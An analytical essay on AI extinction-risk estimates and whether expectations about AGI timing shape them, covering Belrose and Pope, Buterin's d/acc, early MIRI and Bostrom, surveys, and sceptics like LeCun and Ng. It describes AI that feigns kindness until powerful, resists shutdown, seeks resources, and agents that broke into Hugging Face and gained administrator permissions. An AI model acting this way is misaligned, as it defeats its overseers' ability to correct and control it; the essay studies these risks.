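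Another concern is that the future might contain only "zombie" intelligence, meaning capable machines without consciousness, and so no one to enjoy it. Verdon and bayeslord tell people not to worry about this, because conscious intelligence would outcompete the zombie kind. They also suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Neither claim has much support. Competitive success depends on what a system does, so an unconscious machine that did the same things as a conscious one would do equally well.

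The arrival date of AGI doesn't affect the risk for someone who welcomes any intelligent successor. If they welcome only conscious successors, twenty more years could help, because researchers might by then know how to tell which machines are conscious. This reason for caring about dates is unrelated to keeping AI under control.

### Belrose and Pope's 1%

Belrose and Pope take extinction seriously as a bad outcome and accept that AI can have values. Their essay *AI Is Easy to Control* puts the risk of extinction at about 1% and calls it "a tail risk worth considering." The safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this phrase in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), and says he is much more pessimistic.

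Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far more control over AI than evolution or parents have over people. Evolution could influence human values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, and parents can use only praise, punishment and example. Neither can directly adjust the connections in a child's brain, yet most people turn out tolerably decent. AI developers can read and change all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and training adjusts all of them to improve performance. If part of a model were devoted to a secret plan that didn't help with its task, training would tend to overwrite that part with something more useful. Developers can also run as many controlled experiments as they like on a model, which nobody can do with a person. Belrose and Pope conclude that if rough methods work reasonably well on humans, much more precise ones should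 work very well on AI.

Byrnes objects to the claim about secret plans because a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it, however many other thoughts the person has in the meantime. If a future AI learned more like a brain, it might also keep a secret desire. Belrose answers that the argument doesn't depend on AGI resembling today's language models. She thinks it holds wherever developers shape an AI by directly adjusting its internals, and that even a developer who could only use prompts would have an easier job than a parent, because of the experiments.

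Other critics accept that developers have this access but question how useful it is. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that having a model's weights is different from understanding what goes on in them, and that researchers could probably gain this understanding eventually, but perhaps too late. Belrose and Pope have a partial answer, since training can remove a fault without anyone understanding it. But training corrects only what affects the model's score. If a model with bad aims behaves perfectly while developers are watching, there is no error to correct. Training would then remove the bad aims only if they took up enough room in the model to be worth overwriting, and nobody knows if they would.

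Experiments have a similar limit. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that a sufficiently smart AI could not be fooled into thinking that a simulated world was the real one where it could take over. The same doubt applies to Amodei's plan to learn from one model to the next. A more mundane problem is that people can only reward good work if they can recognise it, so once AI does work that nobody can check, training will favour whatever looks good.

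These objections don't show that the risk is high, but they make 1% hard to defend. If there is a 10% chance that current methods stop working on AI far more capable than people, and a 20% chance of extinction if they do, that route alone contributes 2%. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had exactly the access to its model that Belrose and Pope describe, and the agents still did something OpenAI didn't want. Belrose and Pope could give the same answer as the supporters of gradual deployment, that the harm was small enough to correct.

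Their estimate would barely change if AGI came twenty years later. It is already 1%, so it can't fall much, and the argument behind it applies equally in 2030 and 2050 as long as developers still use the same method. The argument would weaken if researchers switched to a kind of AI that developers couldn't adjust so directly. The critics have more reason to care about the date, because extra years of research could let developers understand the weights they already have.

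### Buterin's race between defence and attack

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, partly in response to e/acc, and named his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy, according to ChainCatcher. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described the aim as accelerating technology while favouring what helps people defend themselves over what helps them do harm.

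Buterin reasons from history that the darkest times tend to come when attack is much easier than defence, as when making a virus is easier than developing a vaccine. Some technologies help attackers and others help defenders, and people have some choice over which to develop first, so he thinks they should speed up the defensive ones. He also thinks they should favour technologies that spread power widely, because a small elite with a strong defence could decide what is right for everyone. He wants protection like that of democratic Switzerland rather than that of feudal Europe, with its lords and castles. His examples of progress by January 2025 included open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First read his essay and then launched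 a programme for companies building defensive technology.

Andreessen also wants to use AI for defence against hackers and engineered diseases. He and Buterin disagree about whether AI itself could be the threat. Buterin thinks that building superintelligent AI in the wrong way could cause disaster or permanently disempower humanity. People often quote him as putting the risk at about 10%, usually without a deadline or a definition, so the figure may not be comparable with Amodei's or Hinton's. If it is roughly right, he is a moderate by the standards used for the lab leaders and doesn't belong with the accelerationists who see little risk.

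He told 80,000 Hours that faster-than-exponential growth could let whoever is ahead pull away from everyone else. If one AI project is twice as capable as another and both double in capability every year, the leader stays exactly twice as capable. But if a better AI improves itself faster, so that the rate of growth is itself proportional to capability, the model has the leader's capability going to infinity in the time the follower's takes to double. Real projects would run into shortages of chips and electricity first, but the leader could still end up far ahead. A defence that relies on many people having similar power would then fail.

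This is also the best objection to d/acc. Vaccines and air filters protect people from diseases, and better software security protects them from hackers, but a superintelligence might find an attack that nobody had thought to prepare for. Many technologies also can't be sorted into attack and defence. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

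Buterin's 2025 essay partly answered the objection. Coinlive reports that he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and creating a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. The second proposal fits awkwardly with his dislike of concentrated power, because someone would have to control the pause. It also suggests that he doubts defences alone would be ready in time. In their 2026 debate, Verdon and Buterin disagreed about whether anyone can steer technological progress, and about how to avoid losing control or letting a few people gain too much of it. The date of AGI was not among the main points of dispute in the published summary.

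Dates matter more to Buterin's position than to the others, because his depends on whether defensive technology arrives before superintelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adequate defences are equally likely to become ready in any year from 2030 to 2049, and that superintelligence carries a 15% risk without them and a 3% risk with them. If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2032, there is a 10% chance that the defences are ready, so the risk is 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 15% = 13.8%. If it arrives in 2052, the defences are certain to be ready and the risk is 3%.

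The example assumes that work on defences continues while AI is delayed. Some of it would, since improving ventilation doesn't require superintelligence. But much of the defensive work that Buterin and Andreessen have in mind uses AI, so delaying AI would delay that work too. If both were delayed by twenty years, they would still arrive in the same order, and Buterin would have about as much reason to worry.

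## High risk estimates with distant dates, from early MIRI to Bostrom's Superintelligence

Buterin worries about which technology arrives first, whereas the writers around MIRI in the 2000s and early 2010s had an argument for danger that hardly depends on arrival dates. They have become the standard example of long-timeline pessimists, and people tend to remember them as expecting AGI to be decades away and very likely to kill everyone. Their publications from those years were vague about dates and almost never gave a probability of catastrophe, so they only partly support this reputation.

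### What they wrote about dates and risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008. In 2010 he, Anna Salamon and colleagues summarized the institute's position in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* with Salamon in 2012 and posted *When Will AI Be Created?* on MIRI's website in 2013. Nick Bostrom of Oxford published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2015 Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, set out MIRI's assumptions in *Four Background Claims*.

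| | When AI would arrive | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky (2006)** | No date | No number; people who wrongly believe their AI is friendly could cause a global catastrophe |
| **MIRI (2010)** | No forecast; nobody can be highly confident of AI within several decades | No number; many designs could cause human extinction |
| **Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012)** | A substantial chance before 2100 | No number; an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value |
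| **Muehlhauser (2013)** | Nobody should be 70% confident that it is under 30 years away, or that it is over 100 | No number |
| **Bostrom (2014)** | Survey medians, which he thought gave too little weight to late dates | No number; he asks whether doom is the default outcome |
| **Soares (2015)** | Likely within a century | No number; very intelligent AI won't be beneficial by default |

Yudkowsky gave no probability for AI risk because two methods used for other risks don't work for AI. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts, and physicists can use a well-confirmed theory to rule out some disasters. He thought the lack of such methods made AI more worrying. In 2010 he and his colleagues also declined to predict whether AI would turn out well, because if the outcome were already settled, there would be no point in trying to change it.

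Some less formal remarks come closer to an estimate. A forum post from 2015 or earlier, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asks for the basis of a claim it attributes to Yudkowsky and others. "Medium" could cover almost anything from 20% to 80%, and the poster didn't know what counted as success. Yudkowsky was much bleaker in an exchange with the economist Caplan (2016), saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it continued for two years after an AI passed the hardest possible Turing test, and that he doubted the world would last even that long. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential catastrophe below 25%, but that figure covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

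So these writers were clearly very worried, but anyone who assigns them a p(doom) of 80% or 90% in 2010 is guessing.

Their dates are also less distant than people remember. Muehlhauser's two limits are consistent with a 65% chance of AI by 2043, which might put his median in the 2030s, but they are equally consistent with a 65% chance that AI takes more than a century. He was describing how uncertain people should be, and he and Salamon had warned that anyone with a gut feeling about the date was probably wrong. In a 2009 conversation that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that self-improving AI would obviously arrive within about one to ten decades. Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable.

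Yudkowsky's timeline was short compared with Aaronson's. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never." Muehlhauser cautions that many respondents were students and that some may have been thinking of consciousness. Even so, MIRI's writers probably expected AI sooner than many of their contemporaries, and they were more worried, which fits the timeline-driven account. They also chose to spend their careers on a problem that might have been decades away, which few people would do unless they were already very worried.

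### What experts told Müller and Bostrom

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the best survey from this period and gives dates and risk estimates from the same people. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

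The survey also asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)." The risk figures below are averages, and the years are medians.

| | Replies | Year for a 50% chance | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI** | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
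| **Conferences on AGI** | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| **Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence** | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| **100 most-cited AI authors** | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| **Everyone** | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarized the last row as a chance of about one in three that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. Only 18 of the 31 percentage points are for existential catastrophe, though people sometimes repeat the figure as a one-in-three chance of doom. The figures are conditional on HLMI arriving and have no deadline, so an expert who expected it in 2200 had no arithmetical reason to give a lower number.

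The philosophers' median date was only two years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, yet they gave more than twice the chance of catastrophe, so something other than the date must explain most of that gap. The people at the AGI conferences had both the earliest date and the highest risk estimate, which fits better with the idea that expecting AGI sooner makes people see more risk. But they also gave a 28% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 20% among the most-cited authors. They gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%, and this could explain why they thought both extremely good and catastrophic outcomes were more likely.

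The sample may overstate how worried experts were. Müller or Bostrom had helped organize the conferences behind the two most worried groups, and people who thought the topic was silly had less reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

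Researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed by email at about the same time gave a slightly earlier median date and were much less worried. AI Impacts reports that the 20 who gave full answers had a median of 2035 for AI roughly as good as humans at science and engineering. Most of those he interviewed seemed to find human extinction from AI implausible.

Worry about distant AI is also older than MIRI. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973. The most common prediction was that machines would take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it "negligible," but most of the others called it "substantial" and a few "overwhelming."

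### Almost any goal can go with high intelligence

MIRI's writers and Bostrom could be vague about dates because their argument is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, whenever that is. It begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so an excellent planner could aim to cure cancer or to fill the world with paperclips.

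Yudkowsky thought people resist this idea because every highly intelligent being they have met is human. His example was old science fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off attractive women. The artists had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgotten that a giant insect would presumably prefer other insects. Similarly, people assume that any sufficiently clever machine will want what seems obviously good to them.

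Some philosophers think moral truths exist and that a clever enough being would discover them and act on them. The usual reply is that knowing what is right doesn't make anyone do it, since many clever people commit crimes. Caplan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, still accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice."

A more serious difficulty is that the thesis is only about what is possible. Developers don't pick minds at random, and an AI that learns from human writing and is rewarded for helping people might well end up with decent goals. Belrose and Pope base their 1% estimate on this kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that training a system to behave well doesn't determine what goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which "trained"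 humans to seek nourishing food, yet humans invented sweeteners with no calories.

Belrose and Pope would say that evolution had much cruder tools than AI developers do. The comparison with sweeteners shows that training can go wrong in this way but not how often it will, which is what most of the disagreement about risk is about.

### Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown

Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought an AI with an odd goal would seek energy, materials and computing power, which help with nearly any goal, and would resist being switched off, because a system that is off achieves nothing. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described such tendencies in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. People need some of the same resources to survive, so an AI could kill them without any hostility, as builders destroy an anthill. MIRI added in 2010 that an unsafe AI might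 imitate kindness until it was powerful, because people would destroy it if it revealed its aims too early.

This reasoning is strongest for an AI that wants as much of something as possible, forever, and weaker for one that wants to book a flight and then stop. Critics can also point out that people usually get resources by trading, because fighting is wasteful and risky.

Defenders of the argument reply that companies want AI that can complete long and difficult projects, and that persistence helps with such projects. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks teaches it to keep finding ways around obstacles, including any that people put in its way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gained administrator permissions along the way, although nobody had given them the goal of gaining power. On trade, defenders reply that an AI far stronger than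 humanity would trade only while people had something it couldn't get more easily by taking it. This reply assumes a very powerful AI, so it depends largely on how quickly the AI gains power and whether anyone can stop it.

### A fast takeoff leaves one attempt

Yudkowsky expected AI to jump in ability so suddenly that people would have no time to watch a misaligned AI fail, repair it and try again. If they had that time, strange goals would be only a nuisance. He compared the jump to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite slowly for weeks. A chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes less than one.

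Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could work the same way. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find 0.9994 further improvements on average. The process eventually stops, after an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700 improvements. If the figure is 1.0006, the expected number keeps growing until the AI runs out of something it needs. A tiny change in the AI could therefore change the result enormously.

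The example also explains why he could expect a fast takeoff without expecting AGI soon. Physicists took years to build the reactor, but the reaction then ran at the speed of neutrons. He thought judging the speed of a future AI from the slow progress of AI research was the same mistake as judging the speed of a nuclear reaction from the slow progress of physics.

The reactor illustrates the argument well but is poor evidence for it, because nobody had measured the equivalent number for AI. MIRI acknowledged in its 2010 statement that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which lowers the number. Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in an exchange MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected progress to come from many teams that would share and trade small improvements, so no single project would suddenly outgrow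 the rest of the world. In a later report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser cites another argument for a slow takeoff, from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of HLMI.

Since then, companies have released many models, each somewhat better than the last, which looks more like what Hanson expected. But if Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, the debate is still open.

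Yudkowsky and Soares now rely much less on the speed of AI progress. They argue in their book that even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first time that it is able to defeat humanity. Until then, engineers can test their safety methods as often as they like, but only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must still work afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which can't be brought back for repairs. This is a better argument than the one from sudden jumps, but a slow takeoff would still help, because engineers could test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and might be able to use those systems to monitor the next ones.

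### Human values are hard to specify

People might still be fine if they got the AI's goals right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky thought this was very difficult, because human values are far more complicated than they seem to the people who hold them. In his chapter he discussed computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a weak AI trained on smiling faces would seem to work well, because it could produce more smiles only by pleasing people, but a much more powerful one might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

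He compared this to a story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed the researchers' tests but then failed the army's, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

Writing down a list of rules wouldn't solve the problem either. MIRI's 2010 statement gives the example of an AI with the moral values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

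Today's language models have weakened part of this argument. When asked whether tiny pictures of smiles are what people mean by happiness, they answer no and give a sensible explanation. In 2006 it was reasonable to think that getting a machine to understand such things might be most of the work, but this turned out to be much easier than many people expected.

Yudkowsky replies that understanding was never the main difficulty. He had already considered the objection that a clever AI would know what its programmers meant, and had answered that it would still act on its own goals. This is a fair defence of his consistency. But much of the smiling-faces example's persuasiveness depends on the machine being unable to tell a face from a picture, and developers can now use a model's understanding to judge and correct its behaviour. It is unsettled whether training of this kind makes the model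 adopt its developers' goals as well as understand them, and the orthogonality thesis leads to the same question.

None of these four claims contains a year. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, and thinks catastrophe follows if they all hold, has a conditional risk estimate of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each a 60% chance has an estimate of about 13%. These two people could expect AGI in the same month and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of about five.

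### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a young man in the late 1990s, Yudkowsky rejected the first of these claims. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was truly right and do it, so the best thing anyone could do was build one quickly. He and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute to speed up AI.

He also expected it early. In 1999 he wrote on a mailing list that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to far surpass humanity. In 2001 he hoped that his small team would reach that point between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

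He was optimistic about AI at the time, but not about the world. In the same 1999 message he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, mainly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. AI appealed to him partly because it might arrive in time to prevent such a war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that around 2000 he began to doubt that an AI would necessarily discover the right thing to do. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical work from 2001, he left open whether AI would be benevolent or hostile, safe or uncaring, and tried to design a benevolent one. Over the next couple of years he concluded that his earlier confidence had been badly mistaken and that he might have helped destroy the world if he had been more competent. By 2006 he was writing that the first powerful AI had to be friendly and that someone would have to get this right on the first attempt.

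He had hoped for AI by about 2010, but in 2009 he told Aaronson that it would take somewhere between one and ten decades. If his estimate of the risk had depended on timing, the later date should have made him less worried. He became far more worried instead, because he had changed his mind about whether intelligence brings good values, and that question doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

This is unusually good evidence against the timeline-driven account, because comparing a person with his earlier self removes many of the differences that muddle comparisons between people. But he changed many beliefs between about 20 and 25, and his early dates were partly plans. Someone who decides that building AI quickly would be a disaster will stop planning to build it by 2010, so his growing worry may have helped to push the date back.

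A later change fits the account better. Yudkowsky's *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, published on 1 April 2022, treated humanity's survival as practically unattainable. The date and title made some readers wonder if he was joking, but he has been about as bleak since. This was far below a medium probability of success, and by then people at MIRI also expected AGI much sooner than the ten decades Yudkowsky had allowed. Besides the lack of time, he cited MIRI's years of work on alignment without a solution and his view that hardly anyone else was making a serious attempt.

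### High risk without distant dates by 2022

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, collected numerical risk estimates, which the earlier writers hadn't given. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research groups. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. He also asked how likely the same loss was to result from humanity not doing enough technical safety research.

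Among the 44 respondents, the median risk estimates were 30% for AI not doing what people intended and 20% for too little research, and the averages were about 40% and 30%. Answers to the first question ranged from 2% to 96%. The person who said 2% also gave a 94% chance that people would eventually build AGI, so doubt about its arrival couldn't explain the low estimate.

These figures cover more than extinction, since a comfortable future that fell far short of what was possible could also count. Only 38% of those surveyed replied, and Bensinger cautioned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. He also thought that knowing he was pessimistic might have influenced some answers. In 2017, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from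 those organizations (58%) gave an answer above 10% to the research question.

Bensinger didn't ask about dates in his survey, but in a 2022 forum comment he wrote that the last MIRI person he had spoken to had a median estimate of 14 years until AGI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had a median of 18. He thought the two camps were very close on dates. They were further apart on risk, as MIRI's respondents had generally given much higher estimates than others in his survey. Estimates varied even within Open Philanthropy, where four staff members had put the risk from AI not doing what people intended at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%.

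One colleague's median doesn't show what everyone at MIRI expected. If it was typical, though, MIRI's researchers were no longer long-timeline pessimists by 2022, since fourteen years falls between short and long timelines. Most of them had probably moved their dates earlier and kept the same argument, which was easy to do because the argument contains no dates.

### What twenty more years would have been worth

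MIRI's writers wanted more time. Yudkowsky thought friendly AI would need many years of work in advance. He feared that researchers would perfect powerful methods that couldn't be made safe, and would then have to redo thirty years of AI research. If so, a delay helps only if people use it to work on the right problems.

He thought some kinds of progress during a delay would make matters worse. Faster computers, for example, would let people build AI with less understanding but wouldn't make it easier to give the AI good goals. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, or about 13 points in twenty years. MIRI's 2010 statement describes the same concern more soberly, as a hardware overhang that would let the first capable AI immediately run as many fast copies.

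To illustrate a huge research effort, Bensinger's survey asked people to imagine ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 years of subjective time before AGI arrived, a total of two million researcher-years. One respondent put the chance of a drastic loss from too little research at 98%, and so apparently thought that an effort on that scale could remove most of the danger. But if the 117 or so people who received the survey had worked for twenty extra years, they would have added only about 2,300 researcher-years, roughly a thousandth of that total. Someone can therefore be confident that enough research would solve alignment and still expect a twenty-year delay to help very little.

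Other respondents doubted that any amount of research would be enough. One gave a 20% chance of the loss from too little research and a 90% chance of the loss from AI not doing what people intended. This respondent explained that technical work was necessary but that many other things also had to go right.

MIRI did agree with Amodei on one point. It predicted in the 2010 statement that reducing the risk would become easier as advanced AI got closer, which is also why Amodei places so much value on the last few years before it arrives. Amodei knew MIRI's thinking well. He was one of three people who met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013 to question their plans, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Holden Karnofsky, who called the meeting, said the three of them often told one another that something MIRI was doing was a bad strategy.

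If these writers had expected AGI twenty years later, they would probably have worried a little less, and the difference would have been larger around 2010 than in 2025. More time for research can reassure someone who thinks success has a medium probability, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave almost no room for that in their 2025 book. They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and compare themselves to someone who knows an ice cube will melt in hot water but can't say where each molecule will go. They predict that everyone will die if superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods and understanding, and the prediction would be the same if developers were still using those methods in 2046. Twenty more years would help only if people used them to find different methods, which is why the book calls for an international halt and not just a later start.

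## Whether sceptics think risk is low because AGI is far off

People who expect AGI late and see little danger in it may not base one view on the other, even though they look like the best support for the claim that timelines drive perceived risk. A sceptic who is calm because AGI is distant should say that he would worry if it were close. If he would be just as calm about AGI arriving next year, he has another reason for being calm.

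The best-known sceptics include Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot; and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have written at length about what current AI can't do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

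| | On dates | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ng** | Killer robots possible in the far future (2015) | Can't see how AI would cause extinction (2023) |
| **Brooks** | No malevolent AI for a few hundred years (2014) | Worrying about it is a mistake (2014) |
| **LeCun** | Human-level AI in "several years if not a decade," possibly much longer (2024) | Below 1% (2023) |
| **Mitchell** | No year; early researchers wrongly thought AGI was close (2023) | Calls the warnings "ungrounded speculation" (2023) |
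| **Marcus** | Offered to bet against AGI by the end of 2029 (2022) | Low for extinction, much higher for lesser disasters (2023) |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | Economic effects spread over decades (2025) | No number (2025) |

### Ng and Brooks on the far future

Ng's early view is the clearest case of arguing that risk is low because AGI is far off. At a conference in March 2015, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize Mars and overcrowd it in a few hundred years, and they could deal with the problem then. An overcrowded Mars would be a real problem, so the comparison implies that dangerous AI would be worth worrying about if it were close.

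Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Unlike overcrowding on Mars, AGI is something companies are trying to bring about. This is a good reason to start safety work early, but it doesn't show that Ng was wrong about the date.

By 2023 Ng was giving a different reason. He wrote in June that he couldn't see how AI could cause human extinction, and in December he described trying to make GPT-4 attempt it. He gave the model a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that people were the main cause. It never used the function. The experiment supports confidence in safety training, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But it is weak evidence about more capable systems. The agents that broke into Hugging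 Face in 2026 did serious harm without anyone trying to trick them into it.

Brooks combined several reasons from the start. In a 2014 essay he wrote that worrying about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" was a mistake, because people were confusing recent progress on narrow problems with the far harder job of building a machine with a will of its own. In 2018 he published dated predictions that he reviews every January. He expected a robot that seemed as intelligent and faithful as a dog by 2048, but did not expect one before 2050 that understood people as well as a six-year-old does.

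Brooks had made another argument in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Before anyone builds an evil superintelligence, he wrote, people will live with machines that are merely annoying and then with bad-tempered ones, and they will change both the machines and their surroundings along the way. This argument depends on AI improving gradually. If AI reached human level in 2030 after many small steps, Brooks would have been very wrong about the date, but people would still have had a chance to adapt. A sudden jump in 2150 would give them no such chance.

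### LeCun and Mitchell on machines without drives

LeCun sees very little risk, though his date for AGI isn't especially late. In October 2024 he wrote that reaching human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade," which he said was roughly compatible with Altman's "a few thousand days." He added that it could take much longer, as progress in AI usually does. That same month he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his risk estimate as 0%, although the post Field cites for it is labelled as below 1%.

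He has also argued for calm on the grounds that AGI is far off. In 2024 he wrote that before working urgently on controlling AI much smarter than people, researchers needed some hint of how to build one smarter than a house cat. But he also thinks the desire to dominate comes from being a social animal, not from intelligence. His usual example is the orangutan, which is clever but mostly solitary and shows little interest in dominating others. He expects developers to build AI that plans how to achieve the objectives people give it, within guardrails it can't override.

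Yudkowsky's argument about shutdown still applies to an AI with no wish to rule anyone. LeCun would answer that the guardrails forbid the AI to resist shutdown. So they disagree about whether engineers can write guardrails that still work when the AI is cleverer than they are. If nobody made progress on that question, the answer would be as uncertain in 2074 as in 2034. If LeCun is right that they can, AGI arriving twenty years earlier or later would make almost no difference to the risk.

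Mitchell, who argued alongside LeCun in a public debate on AI risk in June 2023, also gave more than one reason for her scepticism. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes two of them. The first is that people in the 1960s wrongly thought AGI was close, so people who think so today are probably wrong too. The second is that computers aren't alive and can't make their own decisions. The post's author admits being biased and says the summary may misrepresent her.

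Only the first of these is about dates, and it is more a reason to distrust confident predictions than to expect AGI in any particular decade. In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, Mitchell had also objected to stories in which a superintelligent machine told to solve climate change decides to get rid of people. She argued that a machine that clever would surely have the common sense to know that nobody wanted this. If she is right, AI might be most dangerous while it is still fairly stupid, and real superintelligence would make it safer. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly challenges this argument.

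### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow spread and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor present "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting those products. Adoption is usually slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to take decades to spread, even if the methods improve quickly.

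They also expect people to stay in charge. They think that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be controlling it through monitoring, audits and limits on what each system can access. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes them as calling superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized." They think the usual picture confuses intelligence with power, which also depends on tools, resources and other people's cooperation. They give no probability of catastrophe, and argued in 2024 that such estimates were too unreliable to guide policy.

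*AGI Is Not a Milestone*, a May 2025 essay, argues that no particular capability would set off sudden changes in the economy or in the danger to the world. This argument makes the arrival date of AGI much less important, because someone who accepts it could learn that AGI had arrived and not immediately change their risk estimate.

But the argument does rely on the decades between the development of a powerful method and its widespread use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can make AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. The group includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect AI to speed up its own development. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to hold back that acceleration, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research on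 the day they finish training it.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor came close to saying what would follow if AGI came soon. They published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a rapid takeoff. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's calm therefore depends partly on their forecast. They think people can control the AI they expect over the next decade or so, but they don't claim that people could control far stronger AI if it arrived soon.

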